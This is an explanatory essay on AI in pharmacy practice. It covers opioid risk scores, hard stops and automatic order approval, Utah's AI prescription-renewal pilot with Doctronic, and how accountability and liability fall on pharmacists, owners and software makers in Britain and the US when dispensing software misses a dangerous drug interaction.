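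California has banned large pharmacy chains from setting quotas for tasks that require a pharmacist's licence. Such a ban helps, but a chain could obey it and still cut pharmacists' hours. Counting how often pharmacists query prescriptions before and after the software is installed would test more directly whether they still have time for review. If queries fall while the share of faulty prescriptions stays the same, they have probably lost some of that time.

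### Opioid risk scores

A pharmacist has the formal authority to disregard an opioid risk score. NarxCare's Overdose Risk Score does not block a prescription, and its maker, Bamboo Health, warns against relying on it alone. But *AI*, an article by Mahas and Brown in the trade magazine Chain Drug Review, reports that some patients with chronic pain have abruptly lost their medicine after a system flagged them. Patient advocates described people so desperate that they considered street drugs or suicide. These accounts cannot show how often this happens, or how much the scores influenced each decision.

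A pharmacist may still feel unable to use this authority. Pharmacists who supply oxycodone to a patient with a high score will have to explain that decision if the patient overdoses, but they are much less likely to have to explain a refusal that leaves the patient in pain.

The score also gives the pharmacist less information than its three digits suggest. Bamboo Health lists the ten inputs, but the weights matter too. Suppose a simplified model used

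z = −5 + 0.5 × prescribers + 1.5 × high dose,

where "high dose" is 1 if the daily dose exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise. A patient with one prescriber and a high dose has z = −3, and so does a patient with four prescribers and a low dose. The logistic formula gives both a probability of about 5%, but they need different responses. The pharmacist might ask the patient on the high dose about drowsiness and breathing. The patient with four prescribers may simply attend a rural clinic where the doctors keep changing. Mahas and Brown warn that a score could treat rural patients as riskier for this reason.

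Pharmacists can tell the two apart by reading the prescription history, but they cannot see from the score how much each fact contributed to it. Mahas and Brown criticise the company for not disclosing exactly how its algorithm worked. They also report that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention cautioned clinicians about relying on proprietary risk scores.

Evidence that the scores work is limited. Mahas and Brown mention a study suggesting that the Narx Score could be a useful screening tool for opioid risk, but that result would not validate the Overdose Risk Score, which is calculated differently. It would support using the Narx Score to decide which patients to question further, which is a much weaker use than refusing a medicine.

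Overdose deaths are so rare that even a fairly accurate score would mostly flag people who will not die of an overdose. Suppose 100 of 100,000 patients will have a fatal overdose within some period, and a score flags 70 of them along with 10% of everyone else. It would flag 10,060 people, of whom only about one in 144 would have a fatal overdose. The data behind NarxCare's score contained about one death for every 100 other patients, about ten times the rate in this example, so the score's performance on those data could make it look more useful than it would be in a pharmacy.

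A wrong record can also produce a high score. *ChatGPT in Medical Education* (Nguyen, 2024) describes "overlay", in which a computer merges the data of patients with similar details into one chart. A woman's chart might then show three other people's opioid prescriptions. If she says she has never met those doctors, the pharmacist can compare addresses and dates of birth, or phone the pharmacies that supplied the medicines. Nguyen calls it testimonial injustice when a clinician unfairly dismisses a patient's account. Dismissing this woman's account would also mean failing to check a fact that the pharmacist could confirm.

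### Hard stops and rejected claims

A pharmacist's power to override depends on who controls the block. These are the usual arrangements for several American systems:

| System | What the pharmacist can do alone | Who else can change the result |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary interaction alert | Override it, often with a reason | The prescriber, by changing the medicine |
| Overdose Risk Score | Disregard it | No approval needed |
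| Medicare soft edit | Override it with a code | No approval needed |
| Medicare hard edit | Send information that may support an exemption | The insurance plan |
| Insurer's refusal to authorise a medicine | Supply the medicine if the patient pays | The insurer, after a request or appeal |

A refusal to pay can have the same effect as a refusal to supply. A patient who cannot afford a $600 medicine goes home without it, even though the pharmacist has judged it suitable and could lawfully supply it.

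Before insurers pay for some expensive medicines, they require prior authorisation, meaning that they must approve the prescription first. They increasingly automate these decisions. Mahas and Brown describe algorithms that compare a patient's medical history with the policy and can reject a claim without human intervention. They cite a survey of doctors in which automated systems denied certain treatments up to 16 times as often as normal. The figure is alarming but hard to interpret without the normal rate. It would mean 16% of requests if insurers usually deny 1%, but 80% if they usually deny 5%. It is also a maximum for certain treatments, so we can infer little from it about the average medicine.

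Pharmacists have more power when a prescription has run out of refills. In Utah, they can supply an emergency refill of a non-controlled medicine the patient already uses without the prescriber's permission. The refill can be for 30 days or the quantity last dispensed. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, most states allow something similar if the pharmacist cannot reach the prescriber. An emergency refill can keep a patient on a blood pressure drug over a holiday, but the rule does not require insurers to pay for it. It also would not have helped the woman who needed oxycodone, because oxycodone is a controlled drug.

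Giving pharmacists the power to lift every block would be a mistake. In the pill-checking example, most of the remaining errors came from pharmacists who overrode correct warnings. This makes a hard stop reasonable for daily methotrexate, which is rarely the right dose and very dangerous when it is wrong. But the pharmacist should still be able to reach someone who can lift the block before the delay harms the patient. If only a weekday office can lift it, a patient will sometimes go without treatment from Friday evening to Monday.

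### Approving low-risk orders automatically

A hospital can also set its software to approve certain orders without a pharmacist. For example, the software might approve a standard dose of paracetamol for an adult whose record shows no liver disease, allergy or other paracetamol product, so that a nurse can give it immediately. Cegedim Healthcare's "Checked - Auto" label and Titan.X's "full" mode apply the same idea to prescriptions in British pharmacies.

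The best argument for approving low-risk orders automatically is that pharmacists could spend the time on more dangerous ones. Suppose a hospital has 40,000 low-risk orders, and one in 1,000 has a serious problem. If pharmacists took a minute over each order and caught 55% of the problems, as in Shanghai, they would spend 667 hours to find 22 of the 40 problems, or about 30 hours for each one. Automatic approval would make patients safer if pharmacists could find more than 22 equally serious problems by spending those hours on chemotherapy, blood thinners and patients with failing kidneys. This seems quite likely. But if the hospital employed fewer pharmacists instead, patients would lose the protection of those 22 discoveries without gaining any elsewhere.

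Pharmacists may accept such a division. Mahas and Brown describe a design study in which pharmacists favoured automating routine product verification and sending high-risk or uncertain cases to a person. Their preference about product verification is not evidence that automating clinical checks would be safe.

An order's risk also depends on facts that may be missing from the record. Paracetamol is low-risk for most adults, but not for a man with liver disease that nobody has entered. Cegedim Healthcare's program can also rely on a manual check up to six months old, by which time the same prescription may no longer suit the patient. Alan Smith, a family doctor who chairs Utah's medical licensing board, told Perrone that after six months he often finds that a patient's "medical history or situation has changed".

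### Renewing prescriptions by AI in Utah

Since January 2026, people in Utah have been able to renew some prescriptions through Doctronic's chatbot. A patient confirms their identity and answers questions about their health, and the program checks a national pharmacy database for a valid prescription. If it finds no problem, it can send the renewal to a local pharmacy. Otherwise, it transfers the patient to one of Doctronic's doctors. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) reports a price of $4 and about 190 eligible medicines. The program cannot start a new medicine, change a treatment or renew a controlled drug.

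State law normally reserves prescribing for licensed professionals. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) explains that Utah agreed not to enforce its unprofessional-conduct laws against Doctronic as long as the company follows a contract that includes safety and privacy protections. The federal position is less clear. Doctronic regards its AI as part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate, and its executives would not tell Perrone whether they had sought FDA's permission. But FDA's exclusion covers only software that advises health professionals, and its guidance treats software that makes recommendations to patients as a device.

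#### The case for the pilot

Patients who miss a renewal may stop taking a medicine they need. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy cites an estimate linking failure to take medicines as prescribed to about 125,000 US deaths a year. It also reports that 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider and that new patients can wait weeks or months for an appointment. The AI could renew an eligible prescription in minutes, including at night and in languages other than English.

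However, AI renewal could prevent only some of those deaths. In Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, Matt Pavelle, another co-founder, attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting a prescription, including being unable to afford the medicine. Thirty per cent of 125,000 is 37,500, but faster renewal does not help people who cannot pay. Drug Topics' *Utah Launches Pilot Program for AI Chatbot to Renew Prescriptions* (2026) reports that patients must request the renewal themselves online and provide a photograph of an old label. This process may exclude people who are uncomfortable with technology, and it does not help those who discover at the counter that their refills have run out.

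The Office also points out that pharmacists already give emergency refills based on dispensing records. But it concedes that a pharmacist talks to the patient face to face and may remember them, which a text chatbot cannot fully reproduce. Emergency refills are also meant to cover a gap until a clinician can review the treatment, whereas a chain of 90-day renewals could replace that review.

#### What the AI can see

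The database shows which medicines pharmacies have supplied, but it does not reliably show blood test results, recent diagnoses, or notes that a specialist has stopped a drug. The Office acknowledges that these matter most in long-term treatment, which is what the pilot covers. In May 2026 it recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their health record or have a free call with a clinician, but allow them to decline both. It decided against a strict requirement because that would exclude many of the people the pilot is meant to help.

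The list of medicines includes some that need routine laboratory tests, although the Office's main reply to critics is that it leaves these out. Nonalgorithmic notes that levothyroxine, for an underactive thyroid, and sacubitril-valsartan, for heart failure, are on the list and require blood tests for safe use. The Office itself proposed requiring recent blood tests for chlorthalidone, a diuretic already on the list. It also proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, and asking patients on blood thinners about bruising, bleeding, recent procedures and other drugs before each renewal. Any worrying answer would send the case to a doctor.

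These are sensible changes, but Doctronic had been renewing prescriptions for about four months by then. Members of the Utah Medical Board (2026) had objected that every refill needs a fresh assessment and had called for the pilot to stop. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that the pilot was a controlled test in which a doctor reviewed every refill.

#### Results so far

Nonalgorithmic describes a design in which doctors review the first 250 requests in each group of medicines before the renewals go out, and the next 1,000 afterwards. The system then works alone, except for cases it refers to a clinician. Fierce Healthcare reports instead that the company checks 10% of cases in phase two and a random sample in phase three.

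In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. For the other 9%, the first doctor wanted more information and a second doctor reviewed the case. At least one of the two found the renewal appropriate 97% of the time. This appears to be the 97% agreement with human doctors that Doctronic cites publicly.

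The 97% rate of agreement is biased upward because the second doctor saw only the cases in which the first had doubts, so the second review could raise the rate but never lower it. A request for more information may also be the right decision when the AI has only a dispensing record. The Utah Department of Commerce requires a second company, Legion Health, which renews psychiatric medicines, to reach more than 98% agreement over its first 250 requests and more than 99% over the next 1,000. Doctronic's figures would not meet either standard, although the two pilots cover different medicines and may count agreement differently.

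The latest figures come from data that Doctronic reported to the state and that journalists obtained. According to Nonalgorithmic, Doctronic received 2,317 requests between January and September, and its AI completed fewer than 600 of them. In 13 renewals that reviewers flagged for safety concerns, both doctors disagreed with the AI. If those 13 were among the completed renewals, they made up more than 2% of that group. The company reports no adverse events. Utah is now reviewing the results with ten volunteer clinicians.

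We can learn very little from these figures about how the AI would perform alone. In July, Doctronic's doctors were still reviewing every renewal. Deseret News (2026) reported in April that the system would have to refill at least 250 prescriptions in each of nine classes of medicine, or 2,250 in total, before leaving phase one. With fewer than 600 completed renewals by the end of September, it could have reached 250 in at most two classes. Even if every request counted, the requests would have had to be spread almost perfectly evenly across the nine classes to meet the requirement. Nearly all the evidence therefore seems to come from renewals that a doctor could still stop.

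Reviewing a sample afterwards would protect fewer people. Suppose 2% of 1,000 unsupervised renewals are unsafe. A 10% sample would include about two of the 20 unsafe renewals, and those two patients might already have taken the medicine. Sampling can still show that the error rate is too high, but it is slow to reveal rare dangers. If one renewal in 1,000 caused serious harm, a review of 1,000 renewals would have a 37% chance of containing no such case.

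Utah has expanded the experiment before settling these doubts. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that four companies now have pilots and two large health systems have signed on. KLIF's *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?* (2026) reports that the state has also authorised an AI to issue first prescriptions for acne, though a doctor must review every case. Michelle Mello, quoted in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, considers most of the medicines in Doctronic's pilot low-risk but warns that approving one use can quickly lead to a much larger role for AI.

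#### The pharmacist who receives the renewal

Doctronic's AI is designed to replace the prescriber's review, but the pharmacist still does a clinical check. Healthesystems reports that AI renewals carry a label for pharmacists, who can refer any renewal to a Doctronic doctor. Once the doctors stop reviewing renewals in advance, the pharmacist could be the first clinician to consider whether the patient should still take the medicine.

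The pharmacist would have the authority to question the renewal and might know the patient, but often would not have the blood test results that the AI also lacks. A pharmacist with a few minutes per prescription may also assume that someone has already examined the case, which is usually a safe assumption when a doctor wrote the prescription. The label is useful because it warns pharmacists not to assume this about the AI's renewals.

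If a pharmacy also approved unchanged repeats automatically, as Cegedim Healthcare's program does in England, even this check could disappear. The AI would renew the prescription because the patient had taken the medicine before, and the dispensing program would approve it because nothing had changed. Both decisions would rely on the earlier prescription as evidence of safety, and no clinician would have assessed the patient for months.

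### Rules, samples and exceptions

When software makes the decisions, some clinicians write the rules, some review samples of its decisions, and some handle the cases it refers to them. Whether this still counts as professional judgment depends on whether anyone decides what to do for a particular patient.

Someone who writes a rule needs much of the same knowledge and should be able to justify the rule. A clinician who writes the questions for patients on apixaban, a blood thinner, has to know the signs of internal bleeding and decide which answers should send a patient to a doctor. But suppose a woman has black stools, which can be a sign of stomach bleeding, and blames her iron tablets. She answers "no" to the question about bleeding, and the program renews her prescription. The clinician's rule for patients who answer "no" was reasonable, but nobody decided whether her own prescription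 should be renewed.

A pharmacist who receives an exception referred by the software, questions the patient and changes the plan is clearly exercising professional judgment in the ordinary sense, but only for the patients whom the rules select. If pharmacists review a random sample of orders, their role depends on when they do it. A pharmacist who reviews an order before the nurse gives the drug can still decide for that patient. A review a month later is mainly an audit of the system, although the pharmacist may still find a patient who needs a call. Patients outside the sample rely on the software's rules as their safeguard.

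A good rule may protect those patients better than a pharmacist who can spare only ten seconds. The clinicians who maintain the rule then need information about errors among the cases the software approved, time to study them, and the authority to change the rule or suspend the program. In Utah, several doctors and pharmacists reviewed the list of medicines before the launch, but Smith says the medical board learned of the pilot from the news. In July, five AI specialists oversaw the program, and none of them was a doctor. The state has since formed a working group with the board.

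Someone also has to decide how cautious the rules should be. In Doctronic's first five months, the reviewing doctors considered 31% of the AI's clinical referrals overly cautious, and Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more. Doing so would spare some patients an unnecessary conversation with a doctor, but could renew a medicine that another patient should have stopped. This is a clinical decision that affects thousands of people at once, and a company that earns money from each renewal should not make it without clinicians who can veto it.

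## Who answers when the software is wrong

Suppose a 66-year-old woman in England takes methotrexate once a week for rheumatoid arthritis, and her family doctor (GP) prescribes trimethoprim, an antibiotic, for a bladder infection. Both drugs interfere with folate, a vitamin that bone marrow needs to make blood cells, so patients should not normally take them together. An AI in the pharmacy's dispensing system compares the prescription with her record, which lists the methotrexate, and displays "no problems found". The pharmacist looks at the screen for eight seconds, agrees, and supplies the trimethoprim. Ten days later the woman is in intensive care with an infection because she has almost no white blood cells left.

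### Four meanings of "responsible"

Her family might ask who was responsible, which could mean any of four things. Causal responsibility is about what contributed to the harm, whether or not anyone did wrong. Accountability is the duty to explain and justify a decision to a regulator, employer or patient. This duty doesn't depend on harm, so the pharmacist would have to justify supplying the trimethoprim even if the woman had never taken it. Liability is the legal duty to compensate for harm. Blame is the judgment that someone acted badly, given what they knew and could control.

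A person or company can be responsible for harm in one sense but not in others. A pharmacist who supplies penicillin to someone with an allergy that nobody knew about helps cause the reaction, but can justify the decision and deserves no blame. A pharmacy company may have to pay for an employee's mistake even if its managers did everything properly.

| | Part in causing the harm | Accountable to | Would deserve blame if |
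|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacist | Supplied the trimethoprim | GPhC, employer, patient | There was time to read the record |
| Pharmacy owner | Chose the AI and set the workload | GPhC | Nobody tested the AI or followed up its earlier misses |
| GP | Prescribed the combination | General Medical Council, patient | The practice's own records listed the methotrexate |
| Software maker | Sold a program that missed it | MHRA, if the program is a medical device | The maker knew of the fault and did not tell pharmacies |

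The AI helped cause the harm, but it cannot be held accountable or liable. It has no legal personality, according to Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026), so the woman cannot sue it.

### How Britain divides the duties

The GPhC's rule that pharmacists are personally accountable applies to the eight-second look. The pharmacist would have to explain why trimethoprim was suitable for a woman on methotrexate, and "the AI found no problems" does not explain that. The GPhC also expects pharmacists to be trained in any AI tool they use and to raise concerns about AI errors in line with the duty of candour, the duty to be open when something goes wrong. So the pharmacist should presumably tell the family that the AI missed the interaction.

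Owners and superintendent pharmacists must carry out due diligence on AI tools, assess their risks, train staff in their limitations, and monitor them as part of routine quality management. They must be able to show this at an inspection. An inspector might ask whether anyone tested the tool on a list of well-known dangerous drug combinations before installing it, and what the company did when pharmacists reported that the tool had missed one.

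The MHRA, rather than the GPhC, regulates AI products that count as medical devices, but this may involve little outside scrutiny. The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, which the MHRA set up in 2025, found that makers themselves classify many AI products as Class I, the lowest-risk class. As a result, nobody knows much about the risks to patients, according to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*. The owner's checks could be the only independent ones on such a product before patients depend on it.

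### Who would have to pay

Liability is less settled, because few AI cases have reached the English courts. An article published by Chambers, a legal directory, reports no negligence cases so far about pharmacists' use of AI. The most detailed guide is *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a statement by Lavy, Munden and colleagues that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led initiative, published in July 2026. The statement sets out how existing law probably applies, but it does not bind the courts.

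The woman's simplest claim is against the pharmacist. Under the Bolam test, professionals are generally not negligent if a responsible body of their peers would support what they did, but a later case, Bolitho, allows a court to reject that support if it does not withstand logical analysis. Clyde & Co adds that professionals who do not understand an AI tool, or do not properly oversee its outputs, risk a finding of negligence. This pharmacist would probably lose, because both drugs were on the screen and the interaction is well known, so it would be hard to find responsible pharmacists who would defend supplying the trimethoprim.

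The Chambers article draws a lesson from *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025), in which the High Court held that lawyers have a duty to verify case law before relying on it. The comparison is imperfect because a lawyer can look up a cited case and find that it doesn't exist, while a pharmacist who reads "no problems found" has nothing to look up and must notice any problem the software missed. The article also asserts that AI "cannot hallucinate a drug or prescription", but when researchers had leading models transcribe Indian prescriptions, the models invented several entries per prescription.

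Pharmacists could also be negligent for not using AI. According to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?*, the Taskforce found that professionals may be liable for not using it if a competent colleague would have. If accurate interaction checkers become standard, ignoring one may be harder to defend than following it.

If the pharmacist is an employee, the company normally pays, because vicarious liability makes employers liable for their staff's negligence at work. NHS trusts also have a "non-delegable" duty of care, which they cannot pass to a supplier. The law firm Mills & Reeve cites the Taskforce's example of a trust that cannot escape liability for a defective AI diagnostic tool by blaming the developer. It is less clear whether a commercial pharmacy has the same duty.

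The woman could also argue that the company itself was negligent because it never tested the AI. She would then have to prove that a test would probably have prevented her injury. Suppose that a reasonable company would have run the AI on 300 past prescriptions, and that one prescription in 1,000 contains an interaction of the kind it misses. The chance that the test would have included at least one is

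1 − 0.999^300 = 26%.

The test would probably have found nothing, so this argument would fail. It would be much stronger if a reasonable company would have tested a list of known dangerous combinations, because methotrexate with trimethoprim would surely be on it. The claimant need only show, against the pharmacist, that a proper check would have led to a phone call and a different antibiotic. *Clinicians risk becoming ‘liability sinks’ for artificial intelligence* (Lawton, Morgan and colleagues, 2024) describes the clinician at the end of the chain as a "softer target" for this kind of reason.

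The software's maker is the hardest party to sue. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 can make producers liable for defective products without proof of carelessness, but software sold by itself does not fit the Act's definition of a product well. Clyde & Co suggests that radiology equipment with built-in AI might count as a product and that a chatbot may not. A dispensing program seems closer to the chatbot. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, plans to review the definition. The European Union has already extended its rules to software that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026.

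In England the woman could still try to prove the maker was careless, but finding the fault in an opaque program is slow and expensive. If the maker built its program on another company's general-purpose model, that company is even less likely to be a defendant. Legal IT Insider reports that such developers will not usually be liable for harms they could not foresee.

A company that has paid the woman can seek a contribution from the maker, but Lawton and colleagues point out that the maker may have excluded this in its contract. NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the health service in England, predicts in its *guidance on scheme coverage and liability issues* that patients are far more likely to sue the NHS organisation that treated them than the developer.

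These rules could leave an injured patient without compensation. Suppose the interaction had been obscure and the AI program had an excellent record of catching others like it. The pharmacist's reliance on it might then have been reasonable, in which case the negligence claim would fail. If the program isn't a product and its maker took reasonable care, nobody would have to compensate her. This may become more common as AI improves, because relying on an accurate program is easier to defend.

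### American law

A similar case in the United States would raise similar questions, though the law varies by state and juries often decide the facts. The employer would pay for the pharmacist's negligence under *respondeat superior*, the American form of vicarious liability. But courts in many states regard warning patients about a drug's risks as the prescriber's job, and so hold that pharmacists have no general duty to do it.

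There are exceptions when the pharmacy knows something about the particular patient. In *Happel v. Wal-Mart* (2002), the Illinois Supreme Court held that a pharmacy should have warned a woman or her doctor, because it knew about her allergies and that the drug was unsafe for her. The pharmacy in our case had both drugs on record, but its lawyers could argue it did not know of the danger, because the AI had found none.

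Most US states make sellers strictly liable for defective products, so a patient does not have to prove carelessness. American courts have disagreed about whether software counts as a product, so patients in the US might face the same obstacle as patients in England. Full FDA approval protects makers of the highest-risk devices from many claims under state law. Decision-support software that falls outside the FDA's device rules has no such protection.

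*Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Imaging*, a medical review, offers a simple way to divide liability, though it says there is no definitive answer yet. The developer is liable for an autonomous tool that people use correctly, and the clinician is liable when the tool only assists. Under that approach, the pharmacist who clicked "agree" after the eight-second look would be liable, but the AI's developer would have been liable if the AI had cleared the prescription alone.

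Software makers would therefore have a financial reason to keep a pharmacist in the process even if the pharmacist's review prevented no errors. In America, the FDA's exclusion for software that lets professionals review the reasons for its recommendations adds to that incentive. The maker could also argue in court that the pharmacist should have reviewed those reasons.

### Liability sinks and moral crumple zones

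The Pharmacists' Defence Association (PDA) objects to pharmacists carrying the legal risk for systems they don't control, but it does not want to transfer accountability to the software. Mark DasGupta, its director of professional development, told the Pharmacy Show in Birmingham on 11 October 2026 that pharmacists risk becoming "liability sinks" while AI regulation is at an early stage (Bone, 2026, *Pharmacists could become AI 'liability sinks', warns Pharmacists' Defence Association*). The programme note for his talk refers to a "growing gap between professional responsibility and system control" (The Pharmacy Show, 2026, *AI in pharmacy*).

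Lawton and colleagues compare the clinician to a heat sink, the part that draws unwanted heat away from a machine, because the clinician takes on liability for the AI's recommendation despite having little say in how the AI reached it. They also cite Tesla collisions as a more extreme example. In many of these, the Autopilot system gave up control less than a second before impact, too late for the driver to do anything, but British law would probably still hold the driver liable.

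*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019), a study of high-profile accidents involving automated systems, contains an earlier form of this idea. It describes how people can wrongly attribute responsibility to someone who had limited control over a system's behaviour. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a passage quoted by EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers, Elish argues that a moral crumple zone instead protects the technology, at the expense of the nearest human operator.

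Fault matters even when an employer or insurer pays. Vicarious liability depends on a finding that the employee was negligent, and *Artificial intelligence in clinical decision‐making* argues that a lawsuit harms clinicians professionally and personally whoever pays. It also argues that developers who are never liable have little reason to make a program better than it needs to be to sell. The Chambers article warns that insurers may reduce or withdraw cover if a pharmacist did not disclose important information when buying it. A locum who works in a different pharmacy every week may not know which AI tools to disclose.

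The best reply is that clear personal accountability keeps someone's attention on the patient. If the GP, the pharmacist, the owner and the maker all share responsibility, each can assume that another has checked. Patients have also asked for "clear accountability if things go wrong", reports Henrietta Hughes, the Patient Safety Commissioner for England, in MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026).

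The reply is convincing if the pharmacy was quiet that afternoon. The pharmacist had both drug names on the screen and could have phoned the GP. Someone who expected to have to justify the decision might have looked for twenty seconds instead of eight. Calling this pharmacist a liability sink would then excuse a careless check.

Now suppose the company had raised its targets after installing the AI, leaving pharmacists about eight seconds for each prescription the AI had cleared. The pharmacist should have reported that this was unsafe, but most of the blame would belong to the company, because holding pharmacists accountable doesn't give them more time to read. If the company had let the AI clear prescriptions without showing them to anyone, naming the pharmacist as accountable would not have drawn anyone's attention to this patient, and Elish's description would fit exactly.

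Personal accountability can also push a pharmacist towards the decision that is easiest to defend, as with the opioid risk scores. Here that could mean agreeing with the AI, because a pharmacist who wrongly overrides it bears the blame alone.

Lawton and colleagues propose that the software show the facts that matter most, or the likely effects of each option, instead of a verdict to accept or reject. For this woman, it might have listed "methotrexate: can lower blood counts" beside the new antibiotic and left the conclusion to the pharmacist. That could well have helped a pharmacist who had time to read it.

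### What the National Commission recommended

Members of the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare agreed at their second meeting that unclear liability was a significant obstacle to using AI in healthcare (*National AI Commission 2nd meeting public minutes*). The Commission published its *Recommendations for a future regulatory framework* on 10 September 2026, after gathering evidence from more than 12,000 people.

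The Commission recommended a "shared-responsibility model", in which manufacturers, healthcare providers, professionals and regulators each have distinct duties. Contracts between manufacturers and providers should state which risk controls each side will maintain. HTN reports that it wanted to avoid frontline staff being "left carrying the full weight" of responsibility once a tool is in use. The Commission also called for continuous monitoring of AI devices, safety information that the public can search, and fines for manufacturers that break the law. New models would start under close supervision, which the MHRA compares to a learner driver's L-plates.

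These changes might have prevented the woman's injury. If another pharmacy had reported the same miss in the spring, a contract could have required the maker to warn every customer within days. But a contract between two companies does not settle what an injured patient can claim. The Commission recommended that the health department bring organisations together to ensure that patients have access to redress when care falls below a reasonable standard. This is a modest step, and a patient injured by an AI's error might still get nothing if nobody was careless.

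Much remains to be worked out, so Hughes seems too generous in saying that the recommendations deliver the clear accountability patients asked for. According to The Pharmaceutical Journal, the Commission told the government that professionals still need clarity about their responsibilities, which the journal had told pharmacists more than 18 months earlier. A week after the report, the GPhC and other regulators committed to developing joint "high-level principles" on professionals' use of AI (Bone, 2026, *Pharmacy regulator among health bodies committing to joint guidance on AI regulations*). The government promised a formal response "in due course" but does not appear to have published one by early December 2026.

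### What a record can and cannot show

An investigation into the woman's injury would start with the records. NHS Resolution advises organisations to record which AI tools and versions were in use at a given time, and the reasons for following or overriding a recommendation. Clyde & Co recommends that clinicians who use chatbots also record why they used the tool, what they asked it, and how they applied the answer to the patient.

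For a clinical check, a useful record would contain the program's version, the patient information it had, its exact output, what the pharmacist checked independently, anything relevant the patient mentioned, and the decision with its reasons. The software can store the first three automatically. The version matters because the maker may update the program before anyone investigates, and the new version might catch an interaction the old one missed. The pharmacist's part can be short, as in this note, where another pharmacist could check every statement: "AI found no problems. Patient takes methotrexate weekly, so trimethoprim unsuitable. GP agreed to change antibiotic."

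Pharmacists cannot write this much about every prescription. At one minute each, notes on 1,215 prescriptions a week would take about 20 hours. Most pharmacies would probably ask for written reasons only when the pharmacist responds to an alert or overrides the software. Prescriptions that the AI cleared, like the woman's, would then have the least documentation, even though a missed problem is most likely to reach a patient in those cases.

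Even a full record cannot prove that the pharmacist used judgment. A pharmacist might write "AI output reviewed, clinically appropriate" after a careful check, or a button might add it to every prescription. An LLM could write a specific and convincing reason for whichever decision the pharmacist made. Timings are not proof either, because an experienced pharmacist can recognise a dangerous combination in eight seconds, while a distracted one can stare at the screen for a minute without taking it in. It is easier to show that the pharmacist did not use judgment, for example when the record was open for only half a second, which is too short for anyone to have read it.

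Records can also show the owner's part in an error. The logs might show that the eight seconds that look reckless after a serious injury were about what every pharmacist in the company spent on prescriptions the AI had cleared, and that managers saw those figures each month. To find out whether its pharmacists were using their judgment, the company would have needed them to review some prescriptions without the AI and explain their decisions.
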